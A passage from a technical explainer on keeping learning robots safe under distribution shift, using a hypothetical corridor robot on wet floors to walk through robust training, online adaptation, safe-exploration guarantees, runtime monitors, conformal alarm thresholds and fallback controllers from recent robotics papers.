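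An earlier experiment suggests that the level of caution matters more in unfamiliar conditions, and that the best level is hard to guess in advance. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) computed policies for a small grid with lava and a light south wind that sometimes turned the agent. In that wind, the agent avoided the lava at every level of caution. In a light east wind, it ended up in the lava on 34% of runs even at the best fixed level (α = 0.9), and on 49% at the worst. In a light north wind, the best level was α = 0.1, with a 22% failure rate. Schubert and colleagues propose raising caution automatically in unfamiliar states.

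### How large should the set of worlds be?

The main objection to worst-case training is that nobody knows how large the set of worlds should be, and a large set makes the robot overly cautious. Kim and Sreenath accept that preparing for every possible model is too pessimistic. For example, a floor could have almost no friction, and a robot would be certain not to slide on it only if it stayed parked.

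Researchers may choose the set's size by trial and error. For *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers enlarged the set until performance in normal conditions collapsed, adjusted another setting to compensate, and repeated both steps until robustness stopped improving. This shows how much caution the task allows, which need not be related to how slippery the floor will get.

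A set that is too large can also make the robot move dangerously fast. Suppose the corridor engineers lower the smallest friction coefficient in the set from 0.2 to 0.05. To stop in time on that floor, the robot would have to crawl at 0.54 m/s, which loses 55 points. At 1.5 m/s it loses only 30, including collision penalties, so robust training returns to the fast policy, which hits people on ordinary wet floors as well. With these penalties, the switch happens at a friction coefficient of about 0.17. Below that, slowing down loses more points in the worst world than it saves, and robust training considers only the worst world. A strict limit on collisions would prevent the switch, but the robot would then have to crawl on every floor.

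A less extreme method gives bad worlds more weight but still counts the others. Kim and Sreenath multiply each simulated world's weight by e^(−ηJ), so worlds where the policy scores badly count for more, and they cap how far the weights can move. In the example with 2% rain, η = 0.01 raises the weight of wet runs to 14%, and the fast policy's average score drops from 5.8 to −20. Kim and Sreenath report that their method preserves performance in familiar conditions and improves it in unfamiliar ones. The method makes timidity easier to control, but it cannot add a missing hazard, because a world with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever η is. Sets based on KL divergence have the same limitation. The divergence is infinite for any world that produces an outcome the simulator treats as impossible, so no set with a finite radius includes that world.

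SPiDR instead makes the robot cautious only where simulators disagree. This keeps the robot from slowing down needlessly in an empty corridor, but the simulators must still cover a wide enough range of conditions to produce that disagreement.

For a listed hazard, the most practical approach is to base the set on measurements, as with randomisation ranges. The corridor engineers can put the lower end of the friction range slightly below the wet floor's 0.25 and require the robot to meet its collision limit there, but they should not let later data narrow the range too far. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) describes how a policy specialises in past conditions as uncertainty in its simulator shrinks, and so becomes less robust when those conditions change. A month of dry crossings could narrow the corridor's estimated friction to around 0.7 just before the first storm. The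 paper proposes keeping a steady level of uncertainty in the simulator, which here would mean leaving wet floors in the set even after a hundred dry days.

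## Can the robot adapt safely once it is in the rain?

A robot prepared for the worst floor has to drive slowly on every floor. If the corridor robot could adapt, it could cross at 1.5 m/s on dry days and slow down on wet ones. One way to adapt is to keep the policy fixed and give it an estimate of current conditions as an extra input. The other is to retrain the policy, or the simulator it learned in, on data from the real robot. Either way, the robot has to drive on the wet floor to find out what it is like.

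### Estimating grip from recent movement

The best-known method with a fixed policy is rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021. Training takes place in a simulator with varied conditions. A "teacher" policy receives the usual sensor readings, o, and a short code, z, which summarises facts that only the simulator knows, such as the friction coefficient:

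a = π(o, z)

A "student" network then learns to estimate that code from recent sensor readings and the commands that went with them. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared difference between the student's estimate ẑ and the teacher's code z. The real robot has no friction reading, so its policy uses ẑ in place of z.

In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) regard such methods as estimating conditions rather than adapting the policy. Real data change the policy's inputs but not the policy, so the robot can handle only the range of conditions it trained on. The version that did well in Dai and colleagues' slippery-floor test had trained on floors at least as slippery. If the corridor robot trained only on floors with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2, its student never learned to output the wet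 floor's 0.25. It might well output about 0.4, and the policy would then act as if the robot could stop in 0.29 m.

### The robot has to slip first

Rolling at a steady speed takes very little grip, so the robot's sensor readings are almost the same on a wet floor as on a dry one. The wet floor has enough grip to slow the robot at up to 2.5 m/s², so in gentler braking the robot also stops just as it would on a dry floor. It gets clear evidence of water only when it brakes harder than that and slides.

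The corridor robot brakes hard mainly when somebody is in its way. Its first hard stop on the wet floor begins 0.30 m from a person, and it hits them 0.25 s later, after two or three decisions. A student that needed half a second of sliding to recognise a wet floor would do so only after the collision. Even an instant estimate would not prevent this collision, because the robot is already braking as hard as the floor allows, so the estimate can protect only people the robot meets later.

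The robot could instead test its brakes while nobody is near. If it brakes at 3.75 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it loses 0.38 m/s on the dry floor but only 0.25 m/s on the wet one, and an accelerometer can detect the difference. If the robot regains its speed at 1 m/s², a test every metre adds about 2 s to a dry crossing, whereas driving at 1.2 m/s all the way adds 5 s. But a wet patch may begin just after a test, and the robot would not detect it until the next one.

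Ordinary rapid motor adaptation would not teach the robot to make these tests. The teacher already has the true friction value, so a test would only slow it down, and the student learns to estimate the teacher's code but not to gather better evidence for it. A simpler precaution is to start slowly. Han and Feng make this possible without retraining by letting the policy's level of caution change during use.

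### Learning on the real robot

Retraining on real data can take a policy beyond its original range, but it is not always necessary. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training, while tasks that depend on contact, deformation or vision typically need some real data.

As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest study of how to continue training on a real robot, *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*. They did more than 100 training runs on a robot arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car that has to park at a given spot. All three policies did well in simulation but worse in reality. The arm often failed to grasp the cube, and the car overshot its goal.

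In this learning method, a network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the policy, or actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. A critic trained in the dry corridor gives a high estimate to rolling on at 0.40 m from a person, because the robot can still stop in time. On the wet floor the same action leads to a collision, but the estimate stays too high until the critic has trained on enough wet-floor data.

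Such errors can cause what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". The actor shifts towards actions the critic overrates, which takes the robot into situations for which the critic has even less training data. The critic then makes larger errors. Ordinary training can therefore make a working policy worse. In a simulated version of the car task, the critic's overestimates spread as the car's performance fell.

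Their analysis suggests how to stop the spiral. Let e be the critic's error after a change in conditions, and suppose each critic update leaves at most a fraction q of the error, with q below 1. If the actor changes only once every M critic updates, then, to a first approximation,

error in the actor's update ≤ β × c × q^M × e

where β is the actor's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and c measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the actor. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and twenty leave 12%. The team used twenty, along with a very low learning rate for the actor. When they updated the actor after every critic step and gave both the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved.

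In some runs, the team mixed older data with the new and gradually phased out the older data. Keeping the simulator's data made learning faster and more stable. When that data was unavailable, the robot could first collect real data with its original policy, without updating it. The arm did not need this warm start, but the Go1's and the car's performance dropped without it.

With the full recipe, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, and the car parked faster and more precisely. The tests on slippery ground, with the Go1 and a humanoid, took place only in simulation and measured reward, not how often a robot would hurt somebody while learning. On the real robots, people still handled resets and safety.

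The warm start for the car took five runs. If the corridor robot made five wet crossings with its original policy, and somebody stood in its way on one crossing in ten, it would have a 41% chance of hitting at least one person before learning began. Old simulator data can help, but they come from dry floors, where late braking worked. As and colleagues found that relying on real data sooner gave better performance but less stable training.

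### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can instead use the real data to correct the simulator, so that the policy makes its new mistakes in simulation. Dao and Fern did this for a four-legged Unitree Go2, using just over four minutes of data from 64 four-second runs.

Simulated and real runs are hard to compare directly because small differences at the start soon lead to completely different movements. Dao and Fern instead ignore the order of events and compare the overall distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and commands. For each quantity, their program sorts the simulated and real values from smallest to largest and averages the differences between matching pairs. A search algorithm then adjusts the simulator to minimize the total difference, and they retrain the policy in the adjusted simulator.

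In a test on the real robot, a spring tied to one of its back legs changed how it moved. With the original policy, the robot drifted by up to about 2 m in four seconds and failed outright when told to walk sideways in one direction. After one round of correction and retraining, it could walk in every direction tested and drifted by about 0.5 m at most.

The type of correction matters. This correction added a small learned torque to the simulated joint. In a simulated version of the spring test, the researchers instead adjusted only joint friction and inertia, which cannot imitate a spring, and the retrained policies did much worse than the original. The corridor engineers could make a similar mistake by blaming long stops on brakes that respond late. An extra delay of 0.2 s would explain the 0.46 m stop from 1.5 m/s but give the wrong distance at other speeds.

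The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The data therefore contained no successful backward steps. The corrected simulator did not reproduce the cause of the falls, and the retrained policy also fell.

Dao and Fern give two reasons why adding the falls to the data does not solve this. First, falls are chaotic, so the same fault can produce very different movements. Second, the search can match a fall with any simulator change that makes the robot fall over, however unrealistic. A policy trained in that simulator learns to cope with the wrong problem.

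A collision in the corridor would be similarly uninformative, but a slide that ends harmlessly is useful. If the robot brakes fully from speed v and slides a distance d before it stops, the stopping formula gives the friction coefficient directly:

μ = v²/(2gd)

A slide of 0.46 m from 1.5 m/s gives 0.25. So the engineers need slides in an empty corridor, not accidents.

More accurate predictions do not guarantee a better policy, at least when the simulator is itself a neural network. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned 18 copies of a published neural-network simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D, using data from another physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's movements better, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh also trained simulators from scratch, mostly on a published 200-second recording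 in which the robot never falls, and every policy trained in these simulators fell or stood still. The study used no real robot, but it gives the corridor engineers a reason to test the retrained policy itself and not just the simulator's accuracy.

### A robot in new shoes

Changing less of the policy makes retraining faster and may also make it safer. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Unitree Go2, which changed its grip, weight and foot shape. They froze its policy of about 190,000 parameters and trained only about 5,600 new ones. The new parts have no effect at first, so the robot starts with its old behaviour. The largest of these parts can multiply the policy's internal signals only by 0.5 to 1.5 and shift them by at most 0.5.

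Training took 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of movement. The average fall rate across four unusual kinds of footwear, including skates and raised wooden sandals, dropped from 55.4% to 6.3%. All of these results come from simulation.

The tests on the real robot were much narrower. In the one test with measured speeds, the robot wore flat shoes and had to walk backwards at 0.30 m/s. It reached 0.10 m/s before adaptation and 0.25 m/s after. The original policy reached 0.15 m/s without shoes. The adapted robot also crossed a slotted surface that trapped it when it had no shoes. The paper reports no fall rates for the real robot.

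The large drop in falls may also be hard to reproduce on a real robot. Tsuruhara and colleagues say their method is not yet practical for footwear that causes frequent falls, because someone has to stand the robot up each time. The simulated footwear seems to be such a case, since its fall rate was above 50% before training.

The corridor engineers should be wary of copying the reward. During adaptation, it measured only how well the robot followed its speed and turning commands. The original reward also penalized falling, but keeping its terms had made the robot stand still or walk too cautiously. Falls still became rarer without the penalty, because a robot on the ground cannot follow commands. But hitting a person may barely affect how well a wheeled robot keeps its speed, so a reward like this could teach the corridor robot to brake even later.

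Staying close to the old policy doesn't ensure safety either if that policy is itself unsafe in the new conditions. On the wet floor, the corridor robot initially brakes too late, and a small change to its policy may not correct this.

### Should the robot start slowly or gently?

Engineers can restrict a robot's force or speed to limit the harm it does while it learns. In 2017, Held, McCarthy and colleagues proposed adjusting a robot arm's torque limit as it learns, to keep the expected damage below a set level. The same year, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues trained a quadrotor and a small car to go slowly where they were unsure whether they would collide.

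For the corridor robot, a speed limit is better than a limit on braking force. Limiting braking force could prevent slides, but it would also lengthen every stop and keep the robot from detecting the water. At low speed, the robot can measure the friction by braking hard enough to slide, without travelling far.

| Speed before braking | Dry stop | Wet stop | Kinetic energy compared with 1.5 m/s |
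|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 cm | 5 cm | 11% |
| 1.0 m/s | 7 cm | 20 cm | 44% |
| 1.5 m/s | 16 cm | 46 cm | 100% |

At 0.5 m/s, the robot can stop within 0.30 m on any floor with a friction coefficient above about 0.04. So although it has to slip to learn about the floor, it can do this at low speed and away from people. The engineers should still raise the speed limit in stages, because tyres can lose grip on a film of water as they go faster. They also need to lower the limit again when conditions change.

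Tsuruhara and colleagues limited both the speed and the area of the real robot while it learned. Their program sent it to random points inside a 3 m by 2 m box, at no more than 1 m/s forwards or 0.5 m/s sideways, and slowed it near each point. The robot stayed inside the box, and the operator never needed the emergency stop button. However, the program only steers the robot towards points in the box and cannot stop it from sliding out.

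A limit inside the learning algorithm is less reliable than one on the robot itself. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compared constrained training with its own method, which hands control to a recovery policy near danger. On a task with the Go1, one constrained algorithm had a limit of 0.05 on the average cost of falls per run, but the cost settled at 0.96, about 19 times the limit. The algorithm fell more often than one with no limit and earned a tenth as much reward. Constrained algorithms did meet the limit on a task where staying safe was easy.

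### What do the safety proofs assume?

Several papers from 2026 prove that a robot can keep learning after simulation without breaking a safety limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, for example one from a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model that predicts how the robot will move and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The robot tries promising new actions but returns to the cautious policy when the model's pessimistic forecast shows too much danger. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning and that its policy approaches the best possible one.

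This approach protects people in the corridor only if the cautious policy is safe on the real floor and the model's range of uncertainty includes how that floor can behave. The corridor robot's original policy does not meet the first condition in the rain. If the model has data only from dry floors and predicts with little uncertainty that every floor has good grip, it may also return control too late.

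*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains an agent on many related tasks and proves safety while the agent learns a new one. It leaves distribution shift between the training tasks and the new task to future work. A robot trained on dry floors faces this shift when it meets a wet one.

A third approach does not require the simulator to be accurate at all. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, keep a safe policy working on the real robot and test each proposed replacement on the safe policy's recorded runs. The replacement never controls the robot during the test. Their method, Dejavu, gives more weight to a recorded run if the replacement would have been more likely to take the same actions. At each step t, the weight is

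ρₜ = product, over all steps so far, of (replacement's probability of the action ÷ safe policy's probability of it)

The average weighted cost then estimates the cost of the replacement. Dejavu calculates an upper bound on that cost, allowing for chance, and approves the replacement only if the bound is below the safety limit. A bad simulator produces replacements that need more data or fail the test, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

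The guarantee also covers an unlimited number of updates. In the simplest version, a 5% limit on the total risk of ever approving an unsafe policy is split into 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on, so the shares never add up to more than 5%. Dejavu needs less data because it reuses recordings after a failed test and passes the unused risk on to later tests after a successful one.

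The proof rests on four stated assumptions:

- The initial policy is safe, either by design or according to a statistical test on real runs.
- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The weights stay below a known maximum.
- Nobody trains or selects a replacement using real data or test results from the current safe policy.

The limit on the weights keeps each replacement close to the policy before it. If a replacement is twice as likely as that policy to take each of ten recorded actions in a row, the weight is 1,024. Tangri and Calliess cut off weights above the limit, which can make a dangerous replacement look safer than it is. Their check for this is whether the average weight falls below 1, which happens when the cut-off removes too much.

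"Safe" here means that the expected cost is within the limit, so some collisions may still occur. The proof also assumes that the real environment stays fixed. If every recorded crossing comes from a dry month, Dejavu can approve a policy that is dangerous in the rain. The engineers could include wet days by running a slow policy, at 1.08 m/s or less, through the winter. But if that policy never drives at 1.5 m/s, its recordings contain no evidence about a replacement that does.

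## Can the robot notice unfamiliar conditions and respond safely?

The corridor robot can safely drive fast on dry days but has to drive slowly on wet ones, so it needs to tell them apart. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the robot's inputs and predictions are still reliable. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as slowing down or stopping. On a wet floor, the monitor may miss the water, and the fallback may fail because the robot doesn't have enough grip.

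### What a monitor can measure

Many monitors measure how far the robot's current input lies from its training data. Before a neural network chooses an action, it turns each camera image into a list of numbers, its internal features. Engineers can record these features in familiar conditions and calculate their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new list z from the familiar ones is then

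M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With only one feature, this Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose a feature that tracks the floor's shine averages 20 in dry conditions, with a standard deviation of 4. If a puddle raises the feature to 44, the distance is 6.

Another signal is disagreement among several separately trained networks, which tends to grow where they had little training data.

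A monitor can also compare the robot's predicted motion with its actual motion. As in the brake tests described earlier, a tenth of a second of hard braking is enough to reveal a wet floor.

| Signal | Drops on the lens | Shiny puddle | Invisible film of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Probably detects | Probably detects | Misses |
| Disagreement among networks | May detect | May detect | Misses |
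| Predicted and actual motion | Misses | Detects after hard braking | Detects after hard braking |

The film does not change the camera image, so the features stay close to their dry average and every network receives the same input as on a dry floor. A monitor that uses only the camera therefore cannot detect the film, and neither can the policy. Only the motion check can detect it, and only after the robot starts to slide, so the alarm may come too late to protect the first person in the robot's way.

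### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested a monitor on a robot arm that plugs a USB connector into a computer's motherboard. Unsafe events were pressing too hard or entering a forbidden region around the board. The researchers created a shift by adding new objects and rearranging the cables. The Mahalanobis distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and was above 8.5 in the altered ones, so an alarm set at 8.5 would have gone off in every altered run and probably in few familiar ones.

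However, such an alarm would also have stopped every altered run that was going to end safely. The monitor in SEVI is instead meant to predict which runs will go wrong. A single network estimates the risk of a future unsafe event and how well its training data support that estimate. Shithil and Liu compared it with a network that estimates only risk, and with an ensemble of five networks that also measures how much the networks disagree.

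| Monitor | Familiar: unsafe runs caught | Familiar: safe runs passed | Altered: unsafe runs caught | Altered: safe runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 58% | 81% | 51% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five | 82% | 75% | 43% | 85% |
| SEVI | 82% | 86% | 57% | 91% |

Recognizing that a scene is new is much easier than predicting whether the robot will fail in it. The ensemble detected as many unsafe runs as SEVI in familiar conditions, but its detection rate nearly halved after the shift. SEVI did better but still missed 43% of the unsafe runs.

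The monitor was still useful while the arm was learning. When the predicted risk or the uncertainty crossed its threshold, a recovery policy took over and moved the arm away from danger. This policy had learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm back from a near-failure. The arm averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session with both thresholds and 32 with the risk threshold alone. The final policy trained with both thresholds also succeeded more often, 83% of the time compared with 66%. Fifteen unsafe events in three hours may be tolerable when handling a USB connector, but would be far too many if each were a collision with a person. Shithil and Liu state that the method gives no formal guarantee against violations.

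### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

A monitor needs a threshold for its alarm, and conformal prediction is a way to set one from past errors. Engineers choose an acceptable failure rate δ, collect K errors from earlier runs and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold C is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, then

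P(next error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the corridor engineers record how much farther the robot rolls than predicted in 99 dry stops. For a failure rate of 10%, they set the threshold at the 90th smallest error, say 0.03 m. The next dry stop's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictions are poor, although poor predictions produce a larger threshold.

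The engineers calculated a failure rate of 10% on the assumption that the next stop would resemble the previous 99. On the wet floor, the robot rolls 0.46 m instead of the predicted 0.16 m. This error of 0.30 m is ten times the threshold. If every stop that day is wet, the true failure rate is 100%.

Even without a shift, the guarantee also holds only on average. If one stop in ten is wet, both in the recorded data and in use, the threshold can meet its 90% target by covering every dry stop and none of the wet ones.

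### Restoring part of the guarantee

Robust conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the threshold:

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where r is a limit on how far the distribution of errors may move. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, measured this movement in their experiments with a distance under which, roughly speaking, no error grows by more than r. The margin is then r itself. To cover the wet floor, the corridor engineers would need r = 0.30 m, which gives a threshold of 0.33 m. The robot would have to start braking 0.49 m from a person, on dry days as well as wet ones.

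The guarantee holds again, but only for shifts no larger than r. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine r without prior knowledge. The engineers can calculate 0.30 m only because they have measured the wet floor.

To avoid excessive caution, the paper proposes adjusting the threshold to current conditions. The method assumes that the robot can observe a quantity that tracks the shift, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model learns what prediction errors look like at different values of this quantity. During use, the robot observes the current value, generates artificial errors to match, and calculates its threshold from them. The margin then has to cover only the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

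The team tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a robot had to avoid two moving obstacles. Across ten test environments, the obstacles headed for points progressively farther from those in the original data. The team trained the generative model on five of these environments and used the obstacles' average sideways speed as the observed quantity. The target was 90% safety.

When the threshold was set from the original data, a robot that planned its route only once often violated the safety limit. Adjusting the threshold without adding a margin still left some violations. With both, the robot met the target in all ten environments and was almost perfectly safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when the thresholds were wrong, so a robot that keeps observing and replanning depends less on the guarantee.

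Most of the new environments fell between ones the model had trained on, so this was a mild test of unfamiliar conditions. Each planning step also took up to half a second, during which the corridor robot would roll 0.75 m. The robot also has no way to observe an invisible film. A rain sensor or a switch on the door could supply the missing information, but only for water that comes in through the door.

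### Adding difficult runs to the monitor's data

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach and included likely shifts in the monitor's data. The monitor works with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small network called a probe reads the model's internal features at each moment and estimates the risk that the run will fail. Conformal prediction then uses the risk scores of earlier successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment.

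An existing monitor of this kind, SAFE, used only ordinary runs. SAFECAST also used runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, both to train the probe and to set the thresholds. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect monitor scores 1. Each figure is an average over nine threshold settings.

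| Model and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with π₀ on the real arm, its F1 score was well below that of an alarm that always sounds. More than half of those runs failed, so a constant alarm was usually right, and F1 does not count safe runs that are correctly allowed to continue. A constant alarm is useless in practice, but the comparison shows that SAFECAST still missed many failures at its average setting.

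A probe trained in simulation, with thresholds set from a few real runs, did better than one that used the real runs alone. The corridor engineers could do the same by training a monitor on thousands of simulated wet crossings and setting its threshold with a few dozen real ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still drop under shifts missing from the added runs, and that the method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift. None of their added runs changed the physics, for example by making an object slippery.

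### Missed alarms and false alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more safe runs. The right threshold depends on how common danger is and how much harm an interruption causes.

Suppose a monitor in the corridor had SEVI's detection rates after the shift, catching 57% of unsafe runs and passing 91% of safe ones. Suppose also that 2% of crossings are wet, and that at 1.5 m/s the robot would hit somebody on one wet crossing in ten. Over 10,000 crossings, the robot would have 20 collisions without a monitor. The monitor would catch about 11 of them, miss about 9, and raise about 900 false alarms, or roughly 80 for every real one.

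The false alarms cause little delay if the robot responds by slowing to 1.08 m/s. Each adds about 8 seconds, and together they add two hours. Driving slowly on every crossing would add nearly 22 hours. The nine missed collisions matter far more than the delay, so the engineers should lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

Designers can calculate how far to lower the threshold for slowing down. Under the scoring used in earlier sections, the robot loses 7.7 points per crossing by slowing down. If it would lose 1,000 points in a collision, it should slow down whenever the chance of one is above about 0.8%. A 50% threshold would be far too high. However, this calculation needs trustworthy probabilities, and a distribution shift can make those wrong too.

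False alarms do more harm when the response is drastic. If the robot stopped hard at each of 900 false alarms, any of those stops could make it slide on a wet floor.

### A hard stop can fail on the same floor

An emergency stop is the obvious fallback for a robot on wheels. Suppose the corridor engineers set it to trigger 0.41 m from a person, the full stopping distance on a dry floor, including delay and sensor error. On a floor wet from rain, the robot rolls 0.15 m before the brakes take hold, then slides into the person at about 1 m/s. If the wheels lock, it also cannot steer away. The monitor and the emergency stop both worked as designed, but the design assumed the grip of a dry floor.

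If the trigger distance were calculated using figures for wet conditions, the stop would trigger at 0.71 m and the robot would stop in time. A fallback therefore needs its own list of the conditions in which it works, and that list should include more conditions than the policy's.

The earlier the alarm comes, the more gently the robot can slow down and the less grip it needs. If nobody is near, it can slow from 1.5 to 1.08 m/s at 1 m/s², which takes 0.54 m and works on any floor with a friction coefficient above about 0.10. It can then stop within its usual 0.30 m on the wet floor.

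### Going back to a safe point

When a robot arm is heading for a hazard, backing up and trying again is often better than stopping. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an existing vision-language-action model a monitor and a way to retreat, without retraining the model. A trained predictor estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it will happen, with separate estimates for hazards to the robot's body, such as a collision or a jammed arm, and hazards to objects, such as a drop. About once a second, a small decision network chooses whether to carry on, save the arm's current position as a safe point, or go back to a saved one. After going back, the arm tries again, and the second attempt may avoid the hazard because the model chooses its actions partly at random.

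The team tested SafeLoop and several alternatives with the π₀ model on 24 simulated tasks, with 384 runs per method.

| Method | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action from the current position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
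| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Trying a new action without going back helped much less, because an arm that is already wedged may have no good action left. SAFE did better than SafeLoop on body hazards by only about three runs. It did worse on objects because its risk score often rose only after the arm had dropped something.

On a real two-armed robot, the team ran 25 trials each of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. SafeLoop cut hazards by about 78% on average, with about the same success rate. The predictor needed some labelled real images, but the decision network transferred from simulation unchanged.

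The team also tried halting the robot whenever SafeLoop's predictor detected a risk, but the robot then completed almost none of its simulated tasks. That is a good reason for an arm that stacks cups to go back instead of halting, though a failed crossing matters less for a corridor robot that must never hit anybody.

Retreating also works better for a slow arm than for a rolling robot. The corridor robot has to stop before it can reverse, so on a wet floor it may hit the person first. Deciding once a second is also too slow, because the robot rolls 1.5 m in that time. Lou and colleagues note that retreating restores only the robot's own position. It cannot mend a broken cup or undo an injury.

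### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another common fallback is a controller that engineers derive from the laws of physics rather than train. It performs less well than the learned policy, but engineers can analyse it mathematically. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses such a controller with a learning robot. It defines a set of safe states, for example limits on how far a four-legged robot may lean, and a smaller set inside it. The learned policy controls the robot within the smaller set. When the robot reaches the edge of the smaller set, the physics-based controller takes over and brings it back inside. The gap between the two sets leaves room for delays in sensing and acting.

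Ordinary versions of this design rely on a fixed model of the robot, which may be wrong in new conditions. In Real-DRL, the controller updates its model from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. It predicts the robot's deviation e from its target, given an action a, as

e(t + 1) = A e(t) + B a(t) + h(e(t))

where A and B come from the physics and h stands for everything the physics leaves out. The safety proof holds only if h stays within a known bound.

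The team compared several systems on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross uneven ground with unexpected patches of ice.

| System | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Fixed physics model | Fell |
| Neural Simplex | Fixed physics model | Collided |
| Physics-based controller alone | None needed | Finished in 55.5 s |
| Real-DRL | Updated physics model | Finished in 45.3 s |

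Two robots failed even though they had a fallback. The paper reports one outcome per system, so these failures show that a fallback can fail under the same shift as the policy, but not how often. The cautious controller also finished safely without any learned policy and took only 10 seconds longer.

The learned policy also improved by learning from how the controller rescued the robot. On a real four-legged robot, the researchers switched the controller off after 20 15-second practice runs, and the policy stayed safe without it.

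The corridor shows why the bound on h matters. A controller whose model predicts braking at 6.9 m/s² on a floor that allows only 2.5 m/s² is wrong by 4.4 m/s². If the engineers had allowed for an error of only 1 m/s², the proof would not apply. Updating the model helps only if recent data reveal the grip, and data from steady rolling do not. Mao and colleagues accept that the bound may fail in conditions that are hard to predict. They add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and tries to compensate, but no controller can make the robot brake harder than the floor's grip allows.

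### A learned protective policy

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained one policy to do the task and another, the fallback, only to keep the robot from falling. A third network, the safety estimator, predicts how safe the robot will be if it follows the task policy for one more step and the protective policy after that. The robot switches to the protective policy when this estimate falls below one threshold and returns to the task policy when it rises above another. With a single threshold, the robot often switched back and forth and ended up in states unfamiliar to both policies.

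In a new environment, the robot starts with the protective policy alone. It then lowers one threshold a little after each trial until a trial is unsafe, and does the same with the other threshold. The process therefore involves at most two unsafe trials. A standard search method found thresholds that earned more reward, but averaged between 7 and about 10 unsafe trials.

The method depends on the protective policy handling new conditions better than the task policy. Yu and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. They moved both policies to a different simulator and measured how long each kept the robot safe, as a share of the longest possible run.

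| Simulated robot | Task policy | Protective policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 15% | 75% |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 30% | 100% |
| Two-legged walker | 17% | 97% |

This is good evidence for legged robots, which can protect themselves by standing still in a stable pose. Yu and colleagues say the assumption may not hold for other problems, which could include the corridor. In a simulator with dry floors, a protective policy that brakes hard 0.20 m from a person never fails, so it would not learn to brake earlier. The corridor engineers would have to train it on slippery floors or give it a low speed limit. They should also replace people with foam dummies while the robot finds its thresholds, since two unsafe trials could cause two injuries.

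### Staying close to familiar states

A robot can plan to avoid unfamiliar situations instead of waiting for an alarm. The simplest way is to estimate how common each pair of state s and action a was in training, P(s, a), and forbid any action for which this density is below a limit c. But this rule can still allow an action that leads to a state where every action is unfamiliar.

Suppose the robot can pass a pillar on either side. Going left was common in training, with a density of 0.5, but it leads to an alcove where the best available action has a density of 0.01. Going right has a density of 0.2, as does every action after it. With a minimum density of 0.1, the simple rule allows both turns, even though every action in the alcove falls below that limit.

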